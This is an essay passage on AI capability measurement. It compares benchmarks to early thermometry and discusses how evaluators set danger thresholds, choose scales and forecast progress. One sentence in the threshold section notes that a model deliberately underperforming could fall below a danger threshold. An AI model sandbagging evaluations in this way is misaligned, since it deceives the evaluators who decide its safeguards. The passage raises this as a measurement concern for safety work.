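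These findings are compatible because the share of variation that one factor explains depends on which models are in the sample. Suppose general capability has a standard deviation of 10 points among all models since 2023, and a model's particular strength or weakness in a subject has a standard deviation of 3. General capability then explains 100/(100 + 9), or 92%, of the variation in that subject. Among the current leading models, general capability might have a standard deviation of only 2 points, in which case it would explain 4/(4 + 9), or 31%.

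A single factor therefore summarises several years of progress well, but is a poor guide to which of today's leading models is most dangerous. It also describes models that developers have trained in broadly similar ways, so a model trained mainly on biology could have a general score that badly understated its ability in biology. Because benchmarks favour work that is easy to grade, their agreement with each other provides little evidence about how models perform on work that is hard to grade.

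### Fixed points and specific evidence

AI has no reference point quite as fixed as the freezing point of water. Benchmark makers write new tests to suit the latest models, so the reference points shift as the models change. An old model with unchanged weights could be a partial substitute, since evaluators can run it again on any new test. But its results would depend on the conditions, as the boiling point of water depended on the vessel. Claude Opus 4.6's result on one coding test more than doubled with a different scaffold. Evaluators would have to standardise the tools, the number of attempts and the token budget. Even then, they could use the old model only to check whether the measure had drifted, not to learn what a score means outside the test.

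A theory of capability may still come. AI researchers can repeat experiments exactly, retrain a model on different data or disable parts of it, which psychologists can't do with people. Pretraining loss also follows regular laws, although it leaves out much of what later training adds. But early investigators agreed fairly well about which of two objects was hotter, whereas people disagree widely about how capable current AI is. Thermometers with different fluids also gave only modestly different readings, while some AI measures show steady growth and others exponential growth. Thermometry took about two and a half centuries to go from the first instruments to an absolute scale. AI research moves much faster, but companies and governments can't plan on having a theory in time for decisions they face now.

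They can instead ask narrower questions and use evidence suited to each one. To find out whether AI is making cyberattacks worse, for example, they can look at recorded incidents, insurance premiums, the number of reported software flaws and what models do to real software. All of these measures have problems. Premiums rise for other reasons, and victims don't report every attack. But people know what an incident or a dollar is, and everyone can recognise when a forecast of either turns out wrong. Economic figures such as employment are probably the least bad summary of AI's overall effect, though they lag behind what models can do. That lag is a serious drawback when the aim is to prevent harm, so developers also need capability thresholds.

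### What a threshold needs from a scale

A threshold divides models into those at or above a level $C^*$ and those below it. If $g$ is any function that always increases, then

$$C \geq C^* \quad \text{exactly when} \quad g(C) \geq g(C^*)$$

Stretching or squeezing the scale therefore doesn't change any decision, as long as the threshold moves with it. An unnumbered tube of alcohol with a single mark on it can show whether a room is too hot, even if alcohol expands unevenly. The alcohol only has to rise with temperature near the mark, and the mark has to be in the right place.

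The measure has to rank models correctly on the dangerous ability in question, so a general index is a poor basis for a threshold in biology or cybersecurity. It must also still separate models near the threshold. Even on a good scale, a model that deliberately underperforms can end up on the wrong side of the threshold.

Placing the mark requires evidence from outside the scale. In cybersecurity, Claude Mythos Preview can serve as a calibrated point because it reliably built working exploits for flaws in a real browser. A later model belongs above the mark if it does at least as well on tests that can still distinguish the two. Evaluators have no such point for a danger that no model has yet posed. They can instead place the mark at the highest level they have good reason to think is safe and treat anything above it as unknown, much as Japan's tsunami forecasters now treat a magnitude near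 the top of their quick scale. This is cautious, but some models above the mark will be harmless, and evaluators will not be able to tell which ones.

In some American murder cases, whether a defendant can face execution depends on whether their IQ score is above or below 70. Barrett objects in *Barrett View #5* that the calculations behind such scores, including their margins of error, assume that intelligence varies in equal intervals. A cutoff needs only a ranking and a well-chosen point. But a court that treats a 3-point difference as important should be able to explain what 3 points of intelligence are. Similarly, an AI company that starts its safeguards 10 points below a danger level should be able to explain why 10 points is enough.

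The usual reason for such a margin is a forecast of when models will reach the danger level, and forecasts do depend on the shape of the scale. Suppose that a model's capability has been 1, 2 and 3 in successive years and the danger level is 5. A straight line reaches it in two more years. On the scale $e^C$, the values are 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, and the danger level is 148. Continuing at the last year's gain of 12.7 would take about ten more years. A forecaster needs a scale on which past progress has been regular enough to predict later results, but doesn't have to know which scale is the true one.

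Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research depends more directly on intervals, because one way to meet it is for AI to double the pace of progress. Comparing one year's progress with the next requires assuming that a point represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. This is why METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up depended so heavily on how METR assumed difficulty was distributed.

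A company could define the doubling using only a ranking of capability levels, by asking whether AI halves the time it takes to get from one given level to another. The size of the gap between the levels doesn't matter, because it is the same with or without AI, and time is certainly a quantity. The difficulty is estimating how long the same advance would have taken without AI.
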